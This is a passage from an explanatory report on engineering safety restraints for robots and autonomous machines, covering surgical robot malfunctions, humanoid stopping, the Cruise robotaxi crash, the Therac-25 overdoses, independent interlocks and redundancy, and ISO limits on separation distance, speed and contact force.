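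The robots' own safety mechanisms caused many of the interruptions. When a robot detected a fault it could not correct by itself, it raised a system error, and the team had to restart it or stop using it. System errors and video failures appeared in only 7.4% of the reports but accounted for 82% of the restarts and 59% of the conversions. The reports cannot show how many injuries the stops prevented, so a high number of interruptions does not mean the robots stopped too readily.

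A surgical robot can stop without leaving the patient in a safe state, and the team must then deal with the danger. In one reported chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon continued, working the camera by hand instead of converting the procedure. The operation took a very long time, the gas that held the chest open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the outcome to several causes, including inadequate training for such errors.

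Stopping is much less disruptive before the first incision. Teams found 1,019 of the malfunctions before the procedure began, and they had to reschedule or switch technique in only 22 of those cases.

The 10.4% figure is a share of reports, not of operations. The 780 reported conversions come to about one in 2,200 operations. This is a lower bound, because staff and manufacturers do not report every problem, and because the number of operations comes from the manufacturer's investor presentations and may be overstated. Studies from individual hospitals found that equipment failures forced a conversion in 0.9% of operations on average, about twenty times as often. Hospitals that publish their failures may not be typical, so the true rate could lie between the two. The lower bound counts conversions, not harm caused by robots. The people who filed the reports attributed half of the deaths up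 to 2012 to the inherent risks of surgery.

The reports are also a poor guide to trends. The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold from 2006 to 2013 while the number of operations rose tenfold, but some of the increase in reports came from publicity and from a change in how the manufacturer reported broken instruments.

In their July review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) still describe the 2000–2013 analysis as the most comprehensive. Newer studies are narrower. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) examined 521 FDA reports on robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. The reported problem delayed surgery in 28% of cases, by 17.9 minutes on average, and teams abandoned the robot in 71 cases. None cancelled the operation, perhaps because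 a surgeon can finish a hip replacement with ordinary instruments. These reports come from the same FDA database, so they have the same weakness.

Studies that count every operation give malfunction or conversion rates, though their samples are small. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations. In a British series of spinal operations, *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, surgeons abandoned the robot or converted in 2 of 39 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 1.4% to 16.9%. At such rates, a busy hospital should expect to lose the use of a robot during an operation eventually. *When seconds matter*, a 2026 review, recommends that teams agree in advance how long to troubleshoot before converting, and that they practise the conversion in simulation.

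### Robots that fall without power

Cutting the power is meant to make a factory arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* gives the weight of a humanoid as 150 lb (68 kg). If such a robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases 68 × 9.81 × 0.8 = 530 joules, about sixteen times the energy of the same mass rolling at 1.0 m/s. The fall could easily do more harm than whatever prompted the stop.

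Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a cell for a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, to test the limits of ordinary safety equipment. The cell measured 3 m by 1.5 m and had a light curtain across its open side. When someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a radio message and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill. Engineers can assess the curtain and the controller by established methods. But a balancing program replaces the contactors at the end of the factory circuit, and nobody has established its failure rate.

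Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this halt to a category 1 stop. Category 2 looks like the better match, since the motors must stay on after the robot has stopped. The difference matters because a category 1 stop ends in a state that needs no power, while a standing humanoid stays safe only as long as its battery, sensors and software all work.

The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop, and the whole response took up to about 1.1 s. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so someone could cover 1.76 m in that time, more than the width of the cell. The robot might also be walking towards the person. In a further test, the team cut the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 s every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that fell in 22% of such stops would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all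 twelve trials.

An abrupt halt can knock a walking robot off balance, so braking harder does not solve the problem. If one foot is in the air when the stop comes, the robot generally has to put it down before it can stand still. The safe distance must therefore allow for a stop at the worst moment in the stride.

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when a robot would fail to stop safely. They simulated stops from states that the robot passed through while moving objects around a work area, and trained the network on the results. In many of the failures, the robot stayed balanced but its arms hit something as it moved them into its stopping posture. If the network predicts that a safe stop will soon be impossible, it can trigger the stop early and hand control to a fallback program.

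On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones, which would mean many needless stops. In simulation, the network recognised 88.8% of unsafe states on the normal floor but only 74.7% on a floor with more grip, because the robot tended to trip as it braked.

With a stricter threshold, the network caught more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies safety integrity level 2, but that claim goes too far because a score on simulated states is not a measured rate of dangerous failures. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, say that such a monitor cannot by itself support certification.

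No published standard yet defines a safe stop for these machines. According to the original proposal for one, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the rules for driverless trucks exclude balancing robots, and the rules for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around. In June 2026, ISO listed the resulting standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028.

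The draft would not cover a humanoid on a hospital ward, because it applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and leaves out medical robots and exoskeletons. China may set its own rules. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Until such rules exist, a hospital can avoid much of the problem by choosing a robot with a broad wheeled base, which stays upright when its power fails.

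### The Cruise crash

Choosing a safe state is harder when the machine lacks information about what has just happened. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

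The Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 s after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped again 8.8 s after the impact. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

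Cruise had programmed its cars to choose between two safe states after a collision, staying put or pulling over out of traffic, depending on the type of crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software mistook this collision for a side impact and therefore pulled over. Pulling over may well be safer after a minor side impact, because another vehicle could hit a car that is blocking a lane, but it was the more dangerous choice with a person under the car.

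The investigators found no broken part or software malfunction, so a hardware failure rate would not have revealed the risk. The software had lost track of the woman before the impact, and it did not recognise her afterwards even though her legs were in view of a side camera. The car stopped dragging her because of a cruder measurement, wheel slip. Her body was holding the car back, which made a front wheel spin, and the car responded by entering a degraded mode and slowing to a stop. Without that response, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

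Factory machines can guard against this kind of second movement by waiting for a person. After a protective stop, the humanoid in Ding and colleagues' cell stays still until someone has cleared the area and confirmed that it may restart. The Cruise taxi was already moving again when the company's remote staff connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a crash until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. Koopman also suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets encouraged the company to clear the road quickly.

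Waiting can be the better choice even when it's uncertain whether someone is trapped under the car. Suppose that stopping in the lane for a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious second crash, and that this would be as harmful as dragging someone. Moving at once is then better only if the chance that a person is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The available evidence can't establish a chance that low when the car has just hit something that might be a pedestrian. Dragging someone also can't be undone, whereas a car that waits can still pull over later. Moving at once could be the better choice on a railway crossing with a train approaching.

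Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with its update, the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, warned more broadly that further movement after a crash could injure someone or cause another collision. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, ruling out even the higher rate would take 30 million miles without such a collision, so test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem in advance.

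The delivery robot could make the same mistake at walking pace. If it were programmed to park against the wall after any bump, it could drag a fallen patient whose gown had caught under its base. After contact, it should brake, sound an alarm and wait for staff to look underneath. It also needs a manual brake release in case a wheel has stopped on someone's hand.

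## Keeping the restraint independent of what it restrains

If the software that steers a delivery robot also decides when to brake, one mistake, such as overlooking a patient, can cause a collision and keep the robot from stopping afterward. A restraint is independent if it still works when the autonomous component fails. Engineers start by giving the restraint separate equipment, but it and the autonomous component can still share weaknesses that don't appear on a wiring diagram.

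### What has to be separate

On the delivery robot, an independent protective stop might consist of a laser scanner, a small safety controller and two relays (electrically operated switches) in the motors' power supply. When the scanner detects a person too close, the controller opens the relays and spring-loaded brakes engage. The planner runs on a different computer and relies on cameras.

A stop with its own sensor, processor and wiring still works when a camera lens is smeared, the planner's computer crashes, or a cable elsewhere in the robot is crushed. The safety controller can also lose power, so engineers choose relays that a spring holds open and a current holds closed. A flat battery or a broken wire then disconnects the motors.

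The planner must also have no command that switches the restraint off. If the relays are wired in series, any of them can cut the power and none can restore it while another is open. The planner can have its own relay and request a stop, but it can't cancel one. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* applies the same principle to vision-language-action models. It would treat the model's output as a proposal that other layers can reject, and leave the final authority to stop with controllers on the robot. This is a design argument without test results, but it matches long-standing practice in machinery.

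A useful feature can disable a safeguard. In a lift, the delivery robot has to stand closer to people than it does in a corridor, so the scanner needs a smaller detection zone. If the planner sets the zone and misclassifies a busy corridor as a lift, it will shrink the zone just when people are walking past. It is safer for the safety controller to set the zone using its own measurement of wheel speed, and to allow the smaller zone only below 0.3 m/s.

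### Interlocks, watchdogs, paired channels and self-tests

An interlock makes an action impossible unless some condition holds. If the delivery robot must never drive with its arm extended, engineers could put a switch in the arm's cradle and wire it into the motor supply, so that the circuit is complete only when the arm is folded. With the arm lifted, the planner can still command the wheels to turn, but no current reaches the motors. A software check of the arm's position is weaker because it works only if the program runs the check and has correct information.

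A watchdog is a timer that cuts the power unless a computer keeps resetting it. Suppose it counts down from 100 ms and the control program resets it after each cycle. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and a relay opens. At 1.0 m/s, the robot travels up to 0.10 m before the watchdog acts and another 0.33 m while braking. The program should send the reset only after every essential task has run, or a minor routine could keep resetting the timer after the planner has frozen. Even then, a watchdog detects only a missing reset, so it won't stop a program that resets the timer on time but commands the wrong speed.

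In a two-channel circuit, both channels do the same job, each with its own processor and relay, and either can stop the robot. According to ZVEI, a German industry association, such a system can still perform its safety function after one fault, which a single channel generally cannot. The channels can also check each other. *A fail-safe dual channel robot control for surgery applications* (Laible, Bürger and Pritschow, 2004) describes a surgical robot in which two independent processors calculate positions, and the system compares the results before passing them to the motors. If the results differ, the comparison doesn't show which processor is wrong, so the simplest response is to stop. Matching results can still be wrong, since two processors working from the same faulty reading will calculate the same wrong position.

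Self-tests check for faults that normal operation hides. If one of the delivery robot's two relays welds shut, the other still stops the robot and nobody notices the fault. So every morning the safety controller opens the first relay alone, checks that the motors have lost voltage, closes the relay and repeats the test on the second. Opening both at once would not reveal a single welded relay, because one working relay is enough to remove the voltage.

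If each of the two relays has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of welding shut, independently of the other, the chance that both have failed after ten years without testing is about 1 in 10,000. If the relays are tested daily and the robot stays parked after a failed test, it can operate with both welded only if they weld on the same day, which has about a 1 in 36 million chance of happening in ten years. In practice, a power surge that welded both relays at once would be a much more likely cause of failure.

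### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing independent hardware is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Two died from the overdoses, and a third, who already had terminal cancer, died from related complications. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using sources that included lawsuits and regulators' records.

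The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Making X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a metal target. The X-rays then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could give the patient a severe overdose of radiation. The earlier Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware.

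In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons during the eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part did not register the change and left the beam at its X-ray settings, and no check compared the two. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second.

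The machine cut off the beam only after about 0.3 s, because the monitoring software required three high readings in a row. The radiation had also overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed a dose far below the real one and the operator pressed the key to continue. Three weeks later, the same sequence of keystrokes gave another patient in Tyler a fatal overdose.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25 but injured nobody. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it. The students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error, and the protective circuits kept the beam off. The two machines provide a rare direct comparison of the same fault with and without independent hardware.

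A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. This time the program had an interlock, a routine that checked the turntable's position, but a mistake in the same program could cause it to skip the check. This happened whenever a counter stood at zero, which it did on every 256th pass. When an operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam came on with neither the target nor the filter in place.

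Leveson and Turner reject any single explanation and list four contributing factors: poor management and follow-up of incidents, overconfidence in software together with the removal of hardware interlocks, apparently poor software engineering, and unrealistic risk assessments. The missing interlocks explain why a programming error could harm a patient, but not why the overdoses continued for a year and a half. AECL told hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that an overdose was impossible. Its early safety analysis excluded programming errors and assigned the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification. Better follow-up might have prevented the later overdoses even without new hardware. Interlocks could also have protected the first patient if the same kind of error caused that accident, but nobody established its cause.

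An independent restraint also has to measure the right quantity. After the second overdose, a consultant and the Canadian authorities asked for a separate sensor on the turntable. AECL did not install one at the time, and four more overdoses followed. The sensor could have detected the fault in the last one, when the turntable was in the wrong position. It probably would not have prevented the two in Tyler on its own, because the turntable matched the treatment on the screen but the beam was wrong.

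The eventual repairs covered both problems. AECL added the turntable sensor, hardware interlocks and an independent circuit that shut off the beam after a single overly strong pulse. An FDA official could not say that all the software errors had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

### Faults that two channels share

Suppose that two channels each fail on 1% of the occasions when they have to act. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of occasions. Now suppose that one fault in twenty affects both at once, for example because both controllers overheat in the same cupboard. Engineers call this share the common-cause factor, β, and a draft technical report from ISO includes it in failure-rate calculations for two-channel designs. If each channel fails with probability p, then

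chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 5%, shared faults disable both channels on 0.05% of occasions and independent faults do so on another 0.009%. The total, about 0.06%, is six times what it would be if the channels failed independently.

| Share of faults common to both channels | Both channels fail | Roughly one occasion in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 5,000 |
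| 5% | 0.06% | 1,700 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 480 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 200 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

Adding a third channel of the same kind hardly helps. If the shared faults disable all three, the 5% case improves only from 0.059% to 0.050%.

The same problem could invalidate the estimate that the delivery robot makes under one unstopped approach per 10 million hours. That estimate assumed that the planner (one dangerous approach per 1,000 hours) and the stop (one failure in 10,000 attempts) fail independently. If one dangerous approach in twenty has a cause that also blinds the scanner, the rate rises to about one unstopped approach per 20,000 hours, 500 times the original estimate. Even if only one dangerous approach in 10,000 has such a cause, the rate doubles. Thousands of test stops in an ordinary corridor may not reveal these shared causes, because the planner's failures probably happen mostly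 in unusual scenes, such as those with glass doors or low sun. A technician would learn more by testing the stop in places where the planner has already failed.

Backups that work on different physical principles help more than identical spares. A camera and a laser scanner both depend on light, so both can miss a glass door, but a pressure-sensitive bumper would register the contact. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses a points system for precautions against shared faults. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines. Pneumatic and electric solutions*, physically separating the signal paths earns 15 points, while using different technologies earns 20. A design needs 65 points out of 100. The points are a useful checklist, but they do not measure β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. A designer could reach 65 and still overlook the shared fault that matters most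 in a particular building.

A guard that uses the planner's camera can be a poor second channel even if it has a separate processor and carefully tested code. If glare or a dirty lens causes half of the guard's failures and half of the planner's, the 50% row of the table applies. Adding the guard then halves the failure rate, whereas adding an independent guard would cut it a hundredfold.

Sharing a foundation model is harder to assess because there is no separate common part to identify. Suppose one copy of a model plans the robot's errands and another copy, with different instructions, checks the plans. Both learned from the same data, so if the first fails to recognise that a bag of fluid is meant for someone else, the second may well fail too. Using another company's model for one of them removes some of the overlap, but the two models may have learned from much of the same data.

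The practical remedy is to measure how often the guard misses the planner's own mistakes. Suppose the guard misses 1% of dangerous plans in a general test, but 60 of 300 dangerous plans that the planner produced. The relevant miss rate is then 20%. If the planner produces one dangerous plan in 1,000 errands, a dangerous plan gets past the guard in one errand in 5,000. Based on the general test's 1% rate, the expected figure would be one in 100,000. The developer would have to repeat the measurement after retraining either model.

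### ROBODOC's redundant checks

ROBODOC, a surgical robot, cut a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip, following a plan based on a scan of the patient. It grew out of work at IBM and the University of California, Davis, in the 1980s. According to Jung's *ROBODOC® System*, a surgeon set four safety requirements for it: the robot should never move uncontrollably, it should never press too hard, its cutter should stay within a set volume, and the surgeon should always be in charge.

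*Image-directed robotic system for precise robotic surgery including redundant consistency checking* (Glassman, Hanson and colleagues, 1992), a patent, describes an early design that used several kinds of measurement. A separate camera tracked infrared lights on the arm, and a safety processor used their positions to check that the cutter was inside the permitted volume. Gauges on the bone detected when it moved by about 0.1 mm relative to its clamp. A force sensor froze the robot at about 1.5 kilograms-force and cut the power to the arm at about 3. A watchdog also cut the power if the main controller failed to confirm every 16 ms that all was well. After a freeze or a power cut, the robot could move again only when the surgeon allowed it.

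The different sensors could detect errors that others might miss. Measuring the arm's position would not reveal that the bone had slipped, and a slightly misplaced cutter might not produce unusual force. But the safety processor was not fully independent, because it received both the permitted volume and its location from the controller it was checking. If the controller had the wrong location for the bone, the cutter could cut in the wrong place without either computer detecting the error. The camera check was also slow, at three or four times a second, and the cutter could travel about 2 mm before the robot froze.

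Some of the features Jung collected from the later literature are improvements. The safety system had its own processor and a direct connection to the power. It also took the permitted volume from the shape of the implant, independently of the file that contained the cutting path, so an error in that file could no longer distort both the path and its limits.

ROBODOC's engineers also found a flaw in a redundant design before building it. *Surgical and Interventional Robotics* (Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues, 2008) describes how a valve stuck open could start the air-driven cutter while a surgeon was changing the bit. The engineers considered adding a second valve in series, but if either valve stuck open, the other would still turn the cutter on and off, so nobody would know that the protection was gone. Instead, they added an on-screen instruction for the surgeon to disconnect the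 air supply before changing the bit. This was cheap, but it relied on the surgeon following the instruction.

Kazanzides and colleagues also warn against putting two position sensors on the same motor shaft. If the belt between the motor and the joint slips, both sensors will give the same wrong position for the arm. Putting one of them on the joint instead would expose the error.

These precautions did not guarantee good results for patients, because a cutter can stay inside its permitted volume throughout an operation that still leaves the patient worse off. *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) compared ROBODOC with surgery by hand in 154 patients. Surgeons had to abandon the robot in 18% of attempts because the system failed, according to the review *Evidence for robots*. Another review, *Comparison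 of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, gives the trial's dislocation rates as 18% with the robot and 4% by hand.

### Whether extra parts make a machine safer

The 18% figure does not separate real faults from false alarms, but it is grounds for a fair objection. Every safety component can fail and adds connections that someone has to design and test. If each channel of the delivery robot's stop causes one needless halt per 1,000 hours, two channels cause one per 500 hours. A hundred robots, each working 18 hours a day, would then have nearly four needless halts a day, instead of about two with one channel.

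Redundant sensors also never agree exactly. Kazanzides and colleagues note that designers have to allow some disagreement because parts flex, resolutions differ and measurements are taken at slightly different times. Intuitive Surgical (2009), which makes the da Vinci robot, listed similar concerns in its design slides. The machine keeps stopping for no reason if the allowance is too small, and a real fault can go unnoticed if it is too large.

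Needless stops also teach people to ignore stops. One therapist told investigators that a Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to them. After many of these stops, the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in a row.

Whether an extra part is worth adding depends largely on what it can do when it fails. A relay that can only disconnect the motors may halt the delivery robot needlessly, but it can't drive the robot into anyone. Since the robot can safely stand still, twice as many needless halts are worth accepting for far fewer missed stops, provided staff don't start ignoring the halts.

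A needless stop is more serious when the machine is holding up a patient. Designers can then use three channels and have the machine stop only when at least two detect danger. If each channel independently misses 1% of dangers, this arrangement misses about 0.03%, three times as many as a pair in which either channel can stop the machine, but a false alarm from one channel no longer causes a stop. All three channels now share the voting circuit, so it has to be very simple or have a backup.

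The objection holds for parts that duplicate a function without being independent of it. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective after thirty years, Leveson observed that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them. A relay that opens only on command from the planner's computer adds another component that could fail, but provides almost no protection from the planner.

### Protecting the stop from interference

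The stop has to resist being disabled, because staff who are tired of needless stops have a reason to bypass it, and someone with worse motives may want to as well. On the delivery robot, the scanner's settings should sit behind a physical lock and a personal login, and the safety controller should record every change. At start-up, the controller can compare the settings with an approved copy and keep the robot parked if they differ. The channel that delivers software updates, such as a retrained planner, should have no way to alter the safety controller, or one bad update could change both the planner and the controller. AECL's first repair plan for the Therac-25 included a modest version of this protection, a shutdown circuit that only administrative staff could reset.

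The stop must also resist malicious triggering, which is harder because fail-safe machines are designed to stop easily. One robot halted in a corridor is a nuisance, but a hundred halted together could block lifts and delay blood deliveries to an operating theatre. Stopping a machine that supports a patient could injure the patient directly.

The red button on the robot should work for anyone, without a password, because a porter who sees a robot rolling towards a patient has no time to log in. A remote command that halts the whole fleet can reasonably require proof of who sent it, since each robot's own scanner still protects the people nearby. For the same reason, a delivery robot that loses its network connection does not have to stop immediately. It can move slowly to the nearest alcove, as it would after losing its rear scanner, so that interfering with the network cannot leave the whole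 fleet stranded in doorways.

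## Limits on speed, force and space

An independent restraint still needs a rule for when to act. The simplest rules are fixed limits on how fast a machine may move, how hard it may press and where it may go. These limits apply regardless of what the autonomous component commands, so engineers can test them without predicting its behavior. Factories first limited space by keeping people out of a robot's reach, and they learned from fatal accidents what that required.

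### Fences and interlocked gates

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack where a five-storey robot normally fetched castings using one-ton carts with mechanical arms. According to trial testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), he went to get parts himself because the robot had apparently been giving wrong counts of the parts on the shelves. The arm of a cart hit him in the head and killed him. He is the first person known to have been killed by a robot.

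Sullivan, writing for the Michigan Court of Appeals, gives a slightly different account, in which Williams entered to investigate a malfunction. Either way, he was inside because the automation was not working properly, and nothing kept the carts still while he was there. A jury ordered the maker, a division of Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million. Litton later settled and tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had let Williams enter without locking off the machine's power. The state's supreme court rejected Litton's claim (Levin, 1989, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*).

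A fence with an interlocked gate deals with this danger by cutting the robot's power when the gate opens, so nobody has to remember a switch. But the interlock detects only an open gate, so it does not stop the robot when someone climbs over the fence. In Japan in 1981, a maintenance worker named Kenji Urada hopped over such a fence, and a robot arm crushed him. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, adds that Urada's colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

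An American die-casting operator died in a similar way in July 1984. He got past a safety rail without using its interlocked entrance, presumably to clear scrap metal, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. He had finished a robotics course three weeks earlier. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, recommended interlocked gates with a backup, such as a light curtain or floor sensor, that stops the robot when anyone crosses the barrier by another route. It also recommended barriers to keep workers out of the gaps between a robot and fixed objects such as posts. Two years later the United States had a national standard for industrial robots, and OSHA listed it with the alert in its guidance to inspectors.

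### The protective separation distance

A hospital can't fence off its corridors, so a delivery robot has to measure its distance from people and stop in time. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for industrial robots that share space with workers, gives a formula for how much distance it needs. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets it out as

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r.

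Sₕ is how far the person moves before the robot stops. Sᵣ is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and Sₛ is its braking distance. C allows for a body part reaching into the zone before the sensor detects it. The two Z terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

At 1.0 m/s, the delivery robot takes 0.2 s to react and another 0.67 s to brake. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 0.87 = 1.39 m in that time. The robot travels 0.20 m while reacting and 0.33 m while braking, which brings the total to 1.92 m. If the other three terms come to 0.30 m, the robot must start reacting when the person is 2.22 m away. The 0.53 m in earlier calculations is enough only if the person is standing still.

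The distance the person walks makes up nearly three quarters of the 1.92 m. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it then stops sooner, which gives the person less time to walk into it.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Person's approach | Robot's travel | Distance before margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 1.13 s | 1.81 m | 0.93 m | 2.75 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.87 s | 1.39 m | 0.53 m | 1.92 m |
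| 0.6 m/s | 0.60 s | 0.96 m | 0.24 m | 1.20 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.40 s | 0.64 m | 0.09 m | 0.73 m |

The formula holds only if the sensor can detect the person at the required distance. If someone walks out of a side room 1.0 m ahead, a robot travelling at full speed cannot stop in time. Even without margins, it would have to be going slower than about 0.48 m/s, so it makes sense for the robot's map to set a lower speed limit near doors. A running child or a fast electric wheelchair can also exceed the assumed speed of 1.6 m/s. The formula does not prevent people from walking into a robot that has already stopped.

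### Limits on force and pressure

When people and robots have to work too close together to keep a separation distance, contact is likely, so ISO/TS 15066 also limits how hard a robot may touch someone. For most of the body, the specification allows twice as much force in transient contact, where the body part is free to recoil, as in quasi-static contact, where the robot can clamp it against something.

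| Part of the body | Force limit when clamped | Force limit when free to recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None given |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand or finger | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh or knee | 220 N | 440 N |

140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. There is no transient limit for the head because designers are supposed to prevent contact with it.

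The specification also limits pressure, because a modest force can hurt if it acts through a sharp edge. When the back of the hand is clamped, the limit is roughly 200 N/cm². A gripper pressing there with 100 N is within the force limit, but if it presses through a corner of 0.4 cm², the pressure is 250 N/cm², which exceeds the pressure limit. Rounding the corner may be enough to bring the pressure within the limit.

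Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit. The specification models the body part as a spring of stiffness k, so the highest permissible speed of impact is

v = F / √(μk), where μ = mₕmᵣ / (mₕ + mᵣ).

Here F is the force limit, and mₕ and mᵣ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. Suppose the delivery robot has a mass of 60 kg and hits a lower leg. The specification gives the leg a stiffness of 60 N/mm and an effective mass of 75 kg, so μ is 33 kg. With F = 260 N, the limit is 0.18 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, the same model predicts about 1,400 N, more than five times the permitted force.

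Force limits therefore can't replace separation distance for this robot, although padding helps. A foam bumper with a stiffness of 10 N/mm raises the permissible speed to 0.49 m/s, if the foam can compress by at least 26 mm. With that bumper, the robot could move through a crowded lift at 0.3 m/s. If it hit a free leg, it would press on it with about 160 N, but that force would be too much for a leg against the wall of the lift. These are estimates from a simple model, and engineers would check them with a measuring device.

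The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates the contents of ISO/TS 15066, which had been a supplement to it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the second part of ISO 10218 now contains the pressure and force limits and still distinguishes between clamped and free contact. A robot must also have a reduced-speed function that holds it to 250 mm/s or less, by default at performance level d. The contact limits are now among the standard's main requirements, although their legal force depends on where the robot is sold. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard, so the limits may move again.

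### Frail patients

The contact limits suit hospital patients poorly. They aim to spare workers pain or discomfort, according to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that recorded when healthy adults began to feel pain. People with strong bones and sound skin normally feel pain well before they are injured, so a limit based on pain is cautious for them. It is much less cautious for patients whose skin tears easily or who take blood thinners. Patients with nerve damage may feel nothing while an injury develops.

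The higher limits for free contact also assume that a person can move away. A patient lying on a mattress or sitting in a wheelchair often can't, so a designer should use the limits for clamped contact even when there is no wall behind the patient.

The limits hardly address the danger of falling. Suppose a 60 kg person stands with their centre of mass 0.1 m in front of their heels and doesn't step back when pushed. A steady push of 60 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 1.2 = 49 N at a height of 1.2 m would tip them over, and that is about a third of the clamped limit for the chest. A healthy worker would take a step, but a patient recovering from a hip operation might fall and break a bone after a push that didn't hurt.

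The second part of ISO 10218 excludes medical uses, the healthcare of a person, places open to the public, and the hazards of moving robots on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). It covers an arm that sorts samples in a hospital laboratory, because it does not class laboratory automation as healthcare, but it does not cover a delivery robot in the corridor outside. ISO/TS 15066 likewise applied only to industrial robots, though ISO thought its principles could be useful elsewhere and expected its force values to change.

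Until someone measures contact limits for patients, separation distance is the safer basis for a ward. It does not depend on how much force a body can bear, and many patients walk more slowly than the 1.6 m/s used to calculate it. Contact limits can serve as a backup, set lower than those for workers.

### Boundaries for surgical tools

A surgical robot has to touch the patient, so its limit is a boundary around the area where the tool may cut. With Mako, an orthopaedic system made by Stryker, the surgeon moves the saw or burr by hand while a robot arm carries it. Before cutting, the surgeon touches points on the bone so that the system can match the bone to a plan based on a scan. A camera follows markers fixed to the bones, so the boundary moves with the leg.

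The tool moves freely inside the planned region. When it crosses the edge, the arm's motors push back harder the further it goes. If the arm resisted with 20 N per millimetre and the surgeon pushed with 40 N, the tool would still go 2 mm past the edge. A resisting boundary needs a further safeguard, such as switching the cutter off once it is a set distance past the edge. Some handheld tools have no arm to push back, and rely on stopping or withdrawing the cutter instead.

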